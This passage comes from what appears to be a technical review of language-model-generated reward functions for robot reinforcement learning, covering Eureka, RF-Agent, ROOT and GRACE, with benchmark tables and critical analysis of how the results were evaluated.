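| Quadcopter: hover at a point | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Allegro hand: turn an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 23.11 | 24.04 | 2.11 |
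| Franka arm: open a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 10.71 |
| Shadow hand: turn an object | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 9.02 | 14.09 | 1.65 |

RF-Agent beat the human reward on all seven tasks. Its average normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve, but the cabinet task accounts for much of all three averages. On that task, the human reward beat direct training on F by only 0.07, and the standard deviations of those two results are 0.07 and 0.08. The normalised score divides by this small and uncertain difference, which makes it almost meaningless for the cabinet task. Without that task, the averages are 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.19 for Eureka and 1.11 for REvolve.

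The score also has a ceiling on some tasks. For Anymal, a four-legged robot, the best possible result is zero error, and training with the human reward already reached −0.03, so even a perfect policy would get a normalised score of only about 1.01. The large gains are therefore concentrated in manipulation, where the human rewards left much more room for improvement.

Eureka performed worse here than in its original evaluation, falling below the human reward on the ant and the humanoid. One likely reason is the smaller search, since Ma and colleagues had picked the best of five searches of this size. Performance also depends on the language model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average was only 0.63, while RF-Agent's was 1.70. A better search seems to make up for some of the weakness of a smaller model.

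Gao and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini for the ten two-handed tasks, but allowed 512 candidates. They divided these tasks by how often the human reward led to success. On tasks where it usually did, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward, but Eureka and REvolve failed to reach half of human performance on several, such as stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap. On tasks where the human reward usually failed, all three methods did well. A language model is therefore most likely to beat an expert's reward when that reward is weak, as in the kettle example.

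Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the ant, to reduce the chance that the model had seen a suitable reward before. The ant must lie on its back with its feet in the air in one task, and run to a checkpoint and return in the other. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 0.73 and 0.82 on these tasks, while training directly on the success test scored 0.12 and 0.05. The tasks had no human reward for comparison, but the results make it unlikely that the model was just repeating rewards from its training data.

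The progress-based method of Zhang and colleagues, which uses GPT-4o, also did well against expert rewards. On tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, performance dropped considerably when they replaced their progress reward with the expert-written one but still gave the policy its current stage. On two harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded nearly every time, while Text2Reward succeeded less than 15% of the time. However, their method relies on the environment's success test.

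### What happens without a task score?

Besides ranking good rewards, the task score F can correct a misleading description. For example, the benchmark describes the two-handed task DoorCloseOutward as opening a closed door. Gao and colleagues found that the language-model methods did well on this task. Their searches could use F to find out what counted as success. Without it, the model would have had to guess whether the name or the description was right.

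For many behaviours, such as a natural running style, nobody has a formula for F. Researchers have tried several substitutes, using either people or another model as the judge.

#### A person describes what is wrong

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on the running humanoid with human comments in everyday language in place of F. They then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the resulting agent and one of the best agent from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran more stably but slightly more slowly.

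The loss in speed was therefore small, and most of the students evidently thought it worthwhile. Forward speed was only a partial measure of good running. But all 20 students judged the same pair of agents, so the test gives little evidence of how reliably the procedure would work with another person's comments or on another task.

#### People choose between policies

REvolve, from Hazra and colleagues, uses human preferences instead. People compare the behaviour of trained policies, and their choices guide which rewards the search keeps and combines. Comparing behaviour takes less effort than writing a diagnosis, but someone still has to watch the policies.

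The REvolve results in the table above don't show how much this substitution lowers performance. Gao and colleagues wanted a fully automatic comparison, so they ran a version of REvolve that receives feedback from the environment, as Eureka does. These scores therefore measure the evolutionary search, not the value of human preferences.

#### The model ranks trajectories

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) replaces the human judge with GPT-4. GPT-4 first writes a reward function with adjustable numbers, such as the weight for grasping an object. After some training, the system samples trajectories and describes each one in text, using the values of the reward's features at the last step. GPT-4 ranks these descriptions from best to worst, and the system adjusts the numbers so that the reward ranks the trajectories in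 the same order.

GPT-4's rankings contain mistakes, especially when the numerical differences are small, so the method treats them as noisy evidence. If R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the probability that GPT-4 prefers trajectory i to trajectory j is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

The constant β, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.9, controls how consistently preferences follow the reward. If the current reward gives two trajectories totals of 3 and 1, the formula predicts an 86% probability that GPT-4 will prefer the first. If GPT-4 prefers the second, the current reward fits that choice poorly, and the update favours reward values that bring the totals closer together or reverse their order. One surprising choice doesn't necessarily overturn the reward, because the update uses many pairs together.

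Updating reward weights from GPT-4's rankings of trajectories can correct a common fault in shaped rewards. When the robot had to open a cabinet, the reward for reaching the handle was large and the reward for pulling it was small, so the robot kept touching the handle without pulling. GPT-4 ranked trajectories with more pulling higher, so the update gradually raised the weight for pulling.

Zeng and colleagues compared this method with expert-written rewards on six manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark. Performance was similar on five tasks. On the sixth, pushing a chair, their method succeeded 84% of the time, while the expert reward peaked at 35%. Replacing the score with GPT-4's rankings therefore does not seem to have reduced performance much across the six tasks. The update was essential for some tasks, such as picking up a cube and inserting a peg, where the robot almost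 never succeeded with GPT-4's original numbers.

The method still relies partly on the task score. Training stops once the success rate is satisfactory. If the two rankings agree but the success rate remains below a threshold, GPT-4 suggests which numbers in the reward to raise or lower. Zeng and colleagues note that a new policy trained only on the final reward may do worse, because the changing reward had taught the original policy in stages, emphasising first reaching, then grasping, then moving the object. GPT-4 is also given only the last step, so it cannot judge behaviours in which the path matters, such as walking in an S shape.

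Zeng and colleagues also report a large advantage over Eureka on opening a pair of scissors (95% success against 0.2%) and on pushing a door (100% against 0%). These figures probably understate Eureka's performance, because each of its policies trained here for only five epochs (rounds of practice and updating) before it was evaluated. Zeng and colleagues observed that visible progress often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs, and Ma and colleagues had recorded progress on such hand tasks only every 300 epochs.

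#### A model watches the video

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses behaviours that users specify in words, such as "crawl sideways like a crab". A reward for such a behaviour can easily favour a different one. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, which earns plenty of reward for moving forward but isn't a trot.

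ROOT films each trained policy from several angles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes from the video how the behaviour differs from the request. The system stores this description with the reward code and training measurements in a tree of past experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposes which reward to revisit and what to change, criticises the proposal, and settles on a plan, with a separate role for each step. At the end, the system selects the policy whose recorded description best matches the request. Gemini's descriptions largely replace F, although the search also receives measurements such as speed and how long the robot stays upright.

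Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards in each. One of the five, CARD, revises reward code using feedback on trajectories. Another, LAPP, learns a reward from a language model's preferences between trajectories. The score for the first five tasks in the table is a percentage based mainly on whether the feet touch the ground in the right pattern. The score for the last two is forward speed multiplied by survival.

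| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2: trot | 79.6 | 78.1 | 9.8 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Unitree Go2: pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 76.1 | 7.5 | 78.4 |
| Unitree Go2: canter | 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant: crab-crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 31.2 | 47.7 |
| Ant: spider-creep | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.0 | 12.6 | 54.4 | 35.5 |
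| Hopper: hop fast | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah: run fast | 1.79 | 7.08 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 3.42 | 6.99 |

ROOT came first on three tasks and second on the other four. No other method was as consistent, but Text2Reward did much better than ROOT on the crab-crawl, and LAPP did much better on the spider-creep. Eureka almost completely failed at three of the gaits. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not specify which task score Eureka's search used, and a score that measured only forward movement would not have distinguished a canter from any other gait.

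These numbers come from one selected policy per method and task, tested with three random seeds, so they don't measure how much results would vary between complete searches.

Sadikoglu and colleagues also had three other video models rate the behaviours from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the next-best method averaged 3.56. But the models rated LAPP's trot 3.94 even though its measured accuracy was zero, and rated Language to Rewards' trot 4.61 even though its accuracy was 9.8%. Part of the mismatch may come from the accuracy measure, which multiplies separate scores for survival, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so one low score makes the result low. Even so, such ratings are weak evidence that a robot has the right gait. Gemini's feedback during the search could miss similar errors.

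Human raters compared videos of three of the behaviours. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The lower figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

No version of ROOT searched on the final score, so it is unknown how much performance ROOT loses by not using it. The search relies heavily on what it uses instead. On the canter and the two ant gaits, the full system averaged 51% accuracy. This fell to 11% without the record of earlier experiments, and to 2% without the video feedback as well. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test removing only the video feedback, so its value in the full system is unclear.

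None of the simulated tests included a human-written reward, but a test on a physical Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, did. Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred ROOT's trotting policy to the robot without further training and compared it with a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward and with the manufacturer's controller. Over seven or eight trials each, ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing of the diagonal pairs of legs. The manufacturer's controller came closer to the ideal of moving both legs in each diagonal pair at the same moment.

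## How does a language model infer a reward from demonstrations?

The methods described so far start from a description of the task. When the main evidence is recordings of an expert, the search needs a score that can be computed from them. GRACE (Generating Rewards As CodE), which Sapora and colleagues developed at Apple, compares states from the expert's trajectories with negative states, mostly from non-expert agents. A candidate reward function scores well if it gives high rewards to the expert states and low rewards to the negative ones. Computing this score, the candidate's fitness, only requires running the code on stored data, whereas Eureka has to train a policy before it can score a candidate.

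### The procedure

GRACE works as follows:

1. The language model receives some of the expert trajectories and writes an initial set of reward functions in Python.
2. A program runs each function on the stored expert and negative states and calculates its fitness.
3. The search draws parents at random from the current set, favouring those with higher fitness. For each parent, the model receives the code, a sample of the states that the code scores badly, and the rewards it gives them. The model then writes a corrected version.
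4. The search calculates the fitness of the new versions and keeps the best functions, old or new.
5. After a set number of generations (repeats of steps 3 and 4), PPO trains a policy on the fittest function for a limited number of environment steps.
6. This policy's trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes at step 3.

Sapora and colleagues list a set of 20 functions and 100 generations as their settings. In the MuJoCo tests, GRACE added new trajectories ten times. In the BabyAI and Android tests, it never used the learner's trajectories to revise the reward, because Sapora and colleagues found the original recordings sufficient.

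In BabyAI, a hand-written program that solves the mazes supplies the expert trajectories, and an untrained agent supplies the negative ones. A search for a single level uses at most 16 trajectories in total, and a search that covers many levels at once uses eight expert and eight negative trajectories for each level. Each state is a grid in which three numbers describe each cell: the type of object, its colour, and extra information such as which way the agent is facing. In the Android environment, the expert trajectories show people using the Clock app, for example to set a timer, and the negative ones show people using other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. Each state is a structured text listing of everything on the screen.

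Sapora and colleagues gave the model no environment descriptions or source code. However, the Android recordings include the user's instruction, and the printed BabyAI programs read their target from a phrase such as "the red ball". In these cases the model is given a rough idea of the expert's goal and has to infer what success looks like in the grid or on the screen. The MuJoCo robot tests include no instructions, so they are closer to IRL in the strict sense.

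### Scoring a candidate

The fitness formula uses the AIRL discriminator, D_r(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking the recorded action. The fitness of a reward function r is

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}\big[\log\big(1 - D_r(s)\big)\big],$$

where S_e is the set of expert states and S_n the set of negative ones. The first term is close to zero when expert states have high rewards, and the second is close to zero when negative states have low rewards.

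Suppose there is one expert state and one negative state, and π(a|s) is 0.5 for both. One candidate gives the expert state a reward of 2 and the negative state a reward of −1. The discriminator's output is then 0.94 on the expert state and 0.42 on the negative one, so the fitness is log 0.94 + log 0.58, or about −0.62. A second candidate lowers the negative state's reward to −3. The discriminator's output on that state falls to 0.09, and the fitness rises to about −0.16.

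The search chooses parents with probability proportional to exp f(r). For these two candidates, the weights are 0.54 and 0.85, which give probabilities of about 0.39 and 0.61. The weaker candidate so has a good chance of producing offspring, whereas Eureka's search would discard it. The search favours better rewards mainly through step 4, which drops the functions with the lowest fitness.

Both candidates rank the two states in the same order, so the second one's advantage comes only from the wider gap between its rewards. Multiplying the first candidate's rewards by three, to 6 and −3, would raise its fitness to about −0.10 without changing which policy is best. So a candidate with higher fitness does not always capture the task better.

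Because D is a probability, both logarithms are negative or zero, so the fitness can never exceed 0. Sapora and colleagues nevertheless report a "fitness of 1.0", which they explain as giving every expert state a higher reward than every negative state. That is a separation accuracy, and they label it as accuracy in their graphs. The wording is probably left over from the first version of the paper, from October 2025, which used a different formula with a maximum of 1. That formula counted any reward above a threshold as 1 and any other reward as 0, then subtracted the average over the negative states from the average over the successful ones. If seven of eight successful states and ten of 100 negative ones passed the threshold, the fitness would be 0.875 − 0.10, or about 0.78.

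The printed BabyAI programs suit the older formula better. They give 100 for success and between 0 and 1 for everything else. If π(a|s) is 0.5, a program that gives 100 to every successful state and 0 to every other state separates them perfectly, but its fitness under the newer formula is only −1.10, because the discriminator still rates a state with a reward of 0 as more likely expert than not. The BabyAI success rates are also identical in both versions of the paper, so the programs were probably selected with the older formula.

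### Correcting a program from its mistakes

In step 3, the model receives a prompt stating that the parent gave a high reward to a negative state or a low reward to an expert one, with an instruction to fix the error. In the first version of the paper, Sapora and colleagues say they deliberately vary the evidence, showing single states in some prompts and whole trajectories in others, and changing the number of examples. If the parent wrongly rewarded a negative state, the prompt also includes an expert state for comparison. The model must write code that handles variations such as different starting positions, because a program that recognised the exact positions in eight recordings would be useless in a new maze.

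One printed revision corrects the part of a BabyAI reward that reads the instruction. Shortened, the initial version is:

```python
colours = {"red": 0, "green": 1, "blue": 2, "yellow": 3, ...}

if "ball" in txt:
    return "ball"
return "key"
```

By the tenth iteration, it has become:

```python
colours = {"red": 0, "green": 1, "blue": 2, "purple": 3, "yellow": 4, ...}

if "ball" in txt:
    return "ball"
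if "box" in txt:
    return "box"
return "key"
```

In this environment, colour code 3 means purple and 4 means yellow. The initial program checked for a purple ball when the instruction named a yellow one. It also had no entry for boxes, so it treated any instruction about a box as one about a key. Both mistakes lead to low rewards for successful expert trajectories. The prompt then includes an expert state in which the target has colour code 4 and the instruction contains "yellow", which is enough for the model to correct the colour table. The new version still treats anything that is neither a ball nor a box as a key, so an instruction about a door would require another correction.

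In a second printed example, the definition of success changes. An early program gave the full 100 points if the agent was next to the target, or if the target had disappeared from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The later program required the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent. To write this check, the model had to work out which number in the grid stands for which direction. A code comment in the first version of the paper describes this mapping as an empirical finding from the trajectories.

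The successful states alone could not have shown that this change was needed, because an agent with the target directly in front of it is also next to the target. A negative state in which the agent stands beside the target but faces away would expose the mistake. The expert's trajectories can supply such states, because an expert may arrive beside the target before turning to face it, and in BabyAI only the last state of each trajectory counts as a success. The precision of the final reward therefore depends on whether the negative examples include these near misses. Examples of mistakes that an expert never makes, such as going to the wrong object, have to come from the untrained agent. It may make some of these mistakes by chance in a small maze, but it is much less likely to produce a near miss in a long task.

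When one program has to cover many tasks, the model increasingly builds on code it has already written. Sapora and colleagues counted the functions in the multi-task BabyAI search and found that the model wrote many new ones during the first ten generations and then mostly reused existing ones. For example, later programs reused one function, which finds the agent's position, at least five times. At generation 30, the model reorganised the code around a single component that represents the goal.

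### Which expert states count as success?

An expert's trajectory contains many states in which the task is not yet done. A person who sets a timer first opens the app, then the Timer tab, and then types the digits. If all of these screens counted as positive examples, a program that only recognised the Clock app could separate them from the Calculator and Calendar screens without checking anything about timers.

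GRACE therefore has an optional step in which the language model identifies the goal states, where the task is complete. The prompt contains a trajectory and the current reward code, and the model returns the indices of the goal states, or −1 if there are none. The remaining expert states become negative examples. In the timer example, the reward now has to distinguish a correctly set timer from a Timer tab with the wrong digits. BabyAI doesn't need this step because the episode ends on success, so the last state is always the goal state.

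In the first version of the paper, Sapora and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o identifies goal states. It was right 94% of the time when given the states as text, 88% when they were in random order, and 49% when given only images. Adding images to the text lowered the accuracy to 88%. Random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time, since the trajectories averaged about 20 steps.

The model also edited the Android instructions to match what people had done. When a user had been told to set a timer but had not started it, the model added an instruction not to start it. It also identified a recording in which the user had opened a different app, ClockBuddy, so that the search could exclude that recording. These corrections help if the recording is right and the instruction is vague, but if the user forgot to press start, the model makes that mistake part of the goal.

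### Finding patterns in numbers

A language model can easily read text from a phone screen, but a MuJoCo trajectory is a long table of numbers. GRACE lets the model write a debug function along with the reward. The function runs on the stored states, and its output goes into the next prompt. In the MuJoCo tests, the model used it to calculate statistics for each state feature, including the mean, standard deviation and percentiles for expert and negative states. It also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their typical spread.

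Suppose the sixth number in the hopper's state averages 2.0 in the expert's recordings and 0.5 in the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Cohen's d is then (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3, so this number separates the two groups well. The model can add a reward for high values without knowing that the number is the robot's forward speed. The printed reward for the hopper consists entirely of such rules about numbered features. The model can therefore infer a reward from unlabelled data, but the statistics only show how the expert differs from the other agents. If the expert also happens to lean forward slightly, its torso angle may have a high Cohen's d too, and the reward may include it.

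Sapora and colleagues found that the statistics worked well for robots with few state variables but less well for the humanoid. They suspect that the model has trouble reasoning about the humanoid's large arrays of numbers when they appear as text.

### Why search replaces gradient descent

AIRL also maximises a formula of this kind, but its reward is a neural network, so it can calculate how a slight increase in each weight would change the result and then adjust all the weights to improve it. This method doesn't work when the reward is a program, because a program changes in discrete steps. The colour code for yellow is either 3 or 4, and the line about boxes is either there or missing. Most small changes to a program's text either have no effect on its rewards or make it crash.

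Classical evolutionary search deals with this by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. Random edits to Python code would nearly always be useless, so GRACE has the language model propose edits based on specific errors. According to the first version of the paper, evolutionary search is not guaranteed to find the best solution. However, a bad edit does little damage because a new function must outscore existing ones to be kept.

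GRACE still alternates between the two steps of classical IRL. PPO improves the policy, and the evolutionary search changes the reward. Sapora and colleagues also argue that code acts as regularisation, which discourages solutions that fit the examples but do not generalise. A network with millions of weights can easily memorise 16 trajectories, whereas a short program that separates them is more likely to rely on a general rule.

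### Rewards that are correct but hard to learn from

A reward function can separate the stored states perfectly and still fail in training. In the BabyAI level OpenTwoDoors, a function that gives a reward only when both doors are open is correct but sparse, so an untrained agent may never receive one. Partial credit can also lead an agent to a place from which it makes no further progress. Sapora and colleagues found that agents trained on the first reward function for this level could get stuck this way.

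If a reward scores well on the stored data but produces a poor agent, GRACE adds a reshaping step. The model receives complete expert trajectories with the current reward for every state and rewrites the function so that the reward rises from each state to the next. This assumes that an expert is always getting closer to the goal.

For example, the BabyAI programs described above give partial credit of 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps to the target, ignoring walls. An expert walking around a wall may go from 4 steps away to 6, which lowers its reward from 0.20 to 0.14 even though it is on the right path. The reshaping prompt would show this drop, and the model could add credit for reaching the gap in the wall. In OpenTwoDoors, reshaping made training faster and let the agent solve the level.

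The printed Android program for setting a timer also gives partial credit. It adds 0.2 when the Timer tab is open, plus 0.7 times the share of digits typed correctly so far. For a five-minute timer, which the user types as 5, 0, 0, the reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second and 100 after the third.

An agent that receives partial credit at every step may hover near the goal instead of reaching it, as Zhang and colleagues found. In the first version of the GRACE paper, the prompts reduce this risk by requiring a reward of 100 for the goal and less than 1 for every other state. A BabyAI episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that hovers near the goal for the whole episode collects less than 100 in total, which is less than the reward for finishing.

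GRACE's reshaping step requires somebody to notice that the trained agent performs poorly, but Sapora and colleagues do not specify how they judged this. If they used the benchmark's success rate, the true reward influenced the search at this point, even though the fitness formula never uses it. A user without a success test would have to watch the agent to judge its performance.

### When the learner becomes too good

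Step 6 adds all of the learner's trajectories to the negative examples. This is useful early in training, because a learner that collects reward without doing the task produces near misses that random agents rarely provide. For example, if a hopper earns a high reward by falling forward quickly, its trajectories show the model that speed alone is not enough.

But if the reward is right and training succeeds, the learner starts to behave like the expert, and GRACE labels its good behaviour as negative. Suppose the learner reaches the same state as the expert, and π(a|s) is again 0.5. A reward function that correctly gives this state a 2 now scores log 0.94 + log 0.06, or about −2.82. A function that gives it −0.69 scores −1.39, the highest fitness possible for a state that appears equally often in both sets. Lowering the reward for doing the task well therefore raises the fitness. GAIL's reward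 likewise becomes uninformative once the imitation is perfect.

The prompt adds to the difficulty because it presents the learner's good states as errors to correct. The model can follow the prompt only by finding some way the learner differs from the expert, such as a slightly different posture, and making the reward depend on it.

Two features of GRACE limit the damage. The negative set still contains the original random trajectories, so the reward must continue to distinguish competent behaviour from random behaviour. PPO also trains for a limited number of steps instead of until it stops improving, so the learner is less likely to match the expert. In the MuJoCo tests, Sapora and colleagues also updated the reward only if its fitness was low on the new trajectories. However, fitness is low both when the learner has exploited a flaw and when it has mastered the task, so this rule triggers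 an update in both cases.

In the first version of the paper, the language model sorted the states in the learner's new trajectories into successes and failures, so a good learner added positive examples. Sapora and colleagues pointed out that this could help the reward generalise beyond the expert's recordings, but that a single failed state labelled as a success could break the reward function. The published version avoids that risk but accepts the risk of labelling a successful state as a failure.

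### Other ways to learn reward code from recordings

GRACE needs the expert's states in the same format as the learner's, which rules out most videos. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) works directly from video. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the differences between the expert's video and a video of the robot's current behaviour. A second language model uses this description to revise the reward code, and a new policy then trains on the revised reward. Like a gradient in neural methods, the description indicates which way the behaviour should change.

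This method compares whole behaviours, so it needs no negative examples. It also does not penalise a learner for succeeding, because the vision-language model will find few differences to criticise if the two videos look alike. However, it has no numerical fitness score to rank candidates, and every comparison requires a trained policy. *MA-ROESL* (2025), which also learns skills from single videos, criticises earlier work for the time this repeated training takes.

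*Video2Policy* (2025) uses internet videos to create whole training tasks. It first extracts the objects in a video, their sizes and their tracked positions. In a single response, GPT-4o then writes the code for a simulated version of the task, including a success test and a reward function. It later revises the reward in a loop modelled partly on Eureka. Since the model infers both the reward and the success test from the same video, misunderstanding what the person was doing can make both wrong, and the agent may then pass the test by doing the wrong task.

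*ELEMENTAL* (2024) gives a language model the environment's code, a task description and an image of the demonstration, and the model writes a function that calculates relevant features, such as forward speed. A conventional IRL algorithm then learns a reward from those features and the demonstrations. The system compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstration and revises the features. With this method, the language model doesn't have to set numerical weights, which GRACE has to find through repeated edits, but it needs a task description, unlike GRACE.

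A more recent method addresses language models' trouble with long tables of numbers. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, use evolutionary search to write small programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as a ball bouncing or rolling over an obstacle. A detector scores well if objects move similarly in simulations that it describes similarly, and if it adds something that existing detectors miss. Long or slow programs lose points. The detectors turn thousands of coordinates into a short list of named events, which language models interpret more reliably.

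This method is not a form of IRL, because its recordings don't show an expert and its goal comes from a person's written request. But its detectors could in principle give a method like GRACE a more readable account of what an expert did than the averages of numbered features do.

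## How do rewards inferred from demonstrations compare with the true reward and with imitation learning?

GRACE's search ends with a program that separates expert states from other states. Sapora and colleagues tested whether such a program can also train an agent by using it as the reward for PPO and scoring the resulting policy with the benchmark's true reward. In most tests these agents came close to agents trained on the true reward, and in some mazes they did much better. The comparison with imitation learning is harder to judge, because the imitation methods date from 2016 and 2018 and used different inputs in the maze tests.

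### Simulated robots

The robot tests used the MuJoCo tasks in Brax, a physics engine built for fast training. Each number in the table is the average true return over five training runs. The percentages compare this average with the return PPO reached when trained on the true reward. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a fairly small open-weight programming model from Alibaba.

| Robot | PPO on the true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
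|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 (97%) | 2,106 (95%) | 2,056 (93%) | 2,028 (92%) |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 (77%) | 2,229 (83%) | 1,982 (74%) | 2,108 (79%) |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 (91%) | 6,085 (98%) | 5,521 (88%) | 4,308 (69%) |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 (90%) | 5,921 (92%) | 6,521 (101%) | 6,512 (101%) |
| Average percentage | 100% | 89% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

GRACE recovered most of the true return on every robot without access to the true reward or a task description. It did better with the smaller Qwen model than with GPT-4o on three of the four robots, so the result does not depend on one large commercial model.

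The percentages make all the methods look better than they are, because these robots get points just for staying upright. A hopper that balances on the spot for a full episode gets about 1,000 points under the formula given earlier, or 45% of PPO's return. The standard Humanoid task gives five points per step for staying up, or 5,000 over a full episode. If the Brax version does the same and the robots rarely fall, the robot trained with the GPT-4o reward got only about 800 points for moving forward, compared with about 1,450 for the one trained with the true reward. It would then be much slower, even though its total score was 90% as high.

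Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE "consistently matches or outperforms baselines across all tasks with less training data". The claim does not hold on Humanoid in their table, where GAIL and AIRL both beat GRACE by about 600 to 700 points, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. GRACE has an equally clear advantage over AIRL on Ant. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. On Walker, for example, GRACE's standard deviation is nearly 600 points with either language model, while the four imitation averages lie within 250 points of each other. Averaged over the four robots, GRACE with GPT-4o and GAIL both reach 89%.

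Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble with the hundreds of numbers in the humanoid's state, and they list this as a key limitation of writing rewards as code. A neural discriminator, by contrast, takes the whole array as input and can learn which combinations matter.

### Mazes

GRACE's strongest results are on BabyAI. Before training any agents, Sapora and colleagues tested the reward programs on trajectories that the search had not used. Accuracy across the 20 levels was 1.00 when the search had eight expert and eight negative trajectories, and 0.95 when it had eight expert trajectories and one negative. With only one expert trajectory, accuracy was between 0.46 and 0.61, regardless of the number of negative ones.

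They then trained agents for 10 million steps on each level. GRACE had eight demonstrations per level, while GAIL had 2,000. The table shows success rates on ten levels, the average over all 20 (calculated from the individual results), and the results of a multi-task test in which a single reward function has to handle different instructions.

| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
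| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
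| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did better than GAIL on 16 levels and tied on the other four. With only eight demonstrations, GAIL had a success rate close to zero on most levels. GRACE did better than the true reward on seven levels, tied on nine and did worse on four. Its higher average comes from OpenDoorLoc, GoToLocalS8N7 and GoToDoor. Without those three levels, the true reward would have the higher average, 0.69 to 0.66. Small differences mean little because the results include no measure of variation between runs.

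The multi-task scores are surprisingly high, since an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 95% of the time in the multi-task test but averaged only 68% when trained on one level at a time. Either the test used an easier mix of levels (Sapora and colleagues do not specify the mix), or practice on easy levels helped with the hard ones. In either case, one program inferred from demonstrations worked almost as well as the true reward across a set of instructions.

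### Why an inferred reward can beat the true one

An agent can do better at a BabyAI task when it trains on a reward inferred by GRACE than when it trains on the true reward. BabyAI's true reward is sparse, whereas GRACE's reward programs also give partial credit.

In OpenDoorLoc, the agent must open a door that the instruction identifies by its location. PPO collected 640 steps of experience between updates, or about six full-length episodes. If an untrained agent opened the correct door in one episode out of 200, about 97% of the early updates would contain no reward, and PPO would have nothing to learn from. If GRACE's program gave the same partial credit as the printed BabyAI examples, 1/(1 + d) at a distance of d steps, moving from five steps away to four would raise the reward from 0.17 to 0.20. Almost every episode would then give PPO some information about which way to go.

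The score of 1.00 against 0.39 therefore shows that GRACE's reward was easier to learn from within 10 million steps, not that it described the task more accurately. With unlimited training, an agent using the true reward should catch up. A shaped reward written by a person would have been a tougher comparison for GRACE, but the BabyAI tests did not include one.

The robot results fit this explanation. MuJoCo's true rewards already give credit for progress at every step, and GRACE did not beat them on any of the four robots.

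Some levels were too hard for PPO with either reward. On Pickup, for instance, the agent succeeded about 10% of the time with the true reward and 9% with GRACE. These results are weak evidence about the quality of the inferred reward, because PPO could not learn the task even with a perfect success test.

### Phone tasks

The AndroidWorld results add little to this comparison. Sapora and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on three tasks in the Clock app: starting the stopwatch, pausing it, and entering a time for a timer. They plotted the average success rate during training with the true reward and with GRACE's rewards, on an axis that runs only from 68% to 72%. The two curves are similar, but neither shows much improvement.

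In the first version of the paper, Sapora and colleagues explain that the agent was already almost perfect at the two stopwatch tasks before training. If it succeeded every time on those, an overall average of 70% means it succeeded only about 10% of the time on the timer task. The agent thus made little progress with either reward on the only task with much room for improvement. The test therefore shows only that training on GRACE's rewards did no harm, although Sapora and colleagues present it as evidence that GRACE is useful in practice.

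The inferred programs also had perfect accuracy on held-out phone recordings. However, the test included only about six recordings of successful use, 20% of the 28 expert recordings collected. The negative examples came from other apps and should have been easy to reject.

### Is the comparison with imitation learning fair?

In the BabyAI tests, GRACE and GAIL used the same version of PPO, the same type of agent and the same settings, but their reward models received different inputs. GRACE's programs work on BabyAI's numeric grid. GAIL's reward model was a vision-language model with half a billion parameters, which Sapora and colleagues fine-tuned on images of the maze. To recognise that the agent has found a red ball, GRACE's program looks up two numbers, while GAIL's model has to learn what a red ball looks like and where the agent is facing.

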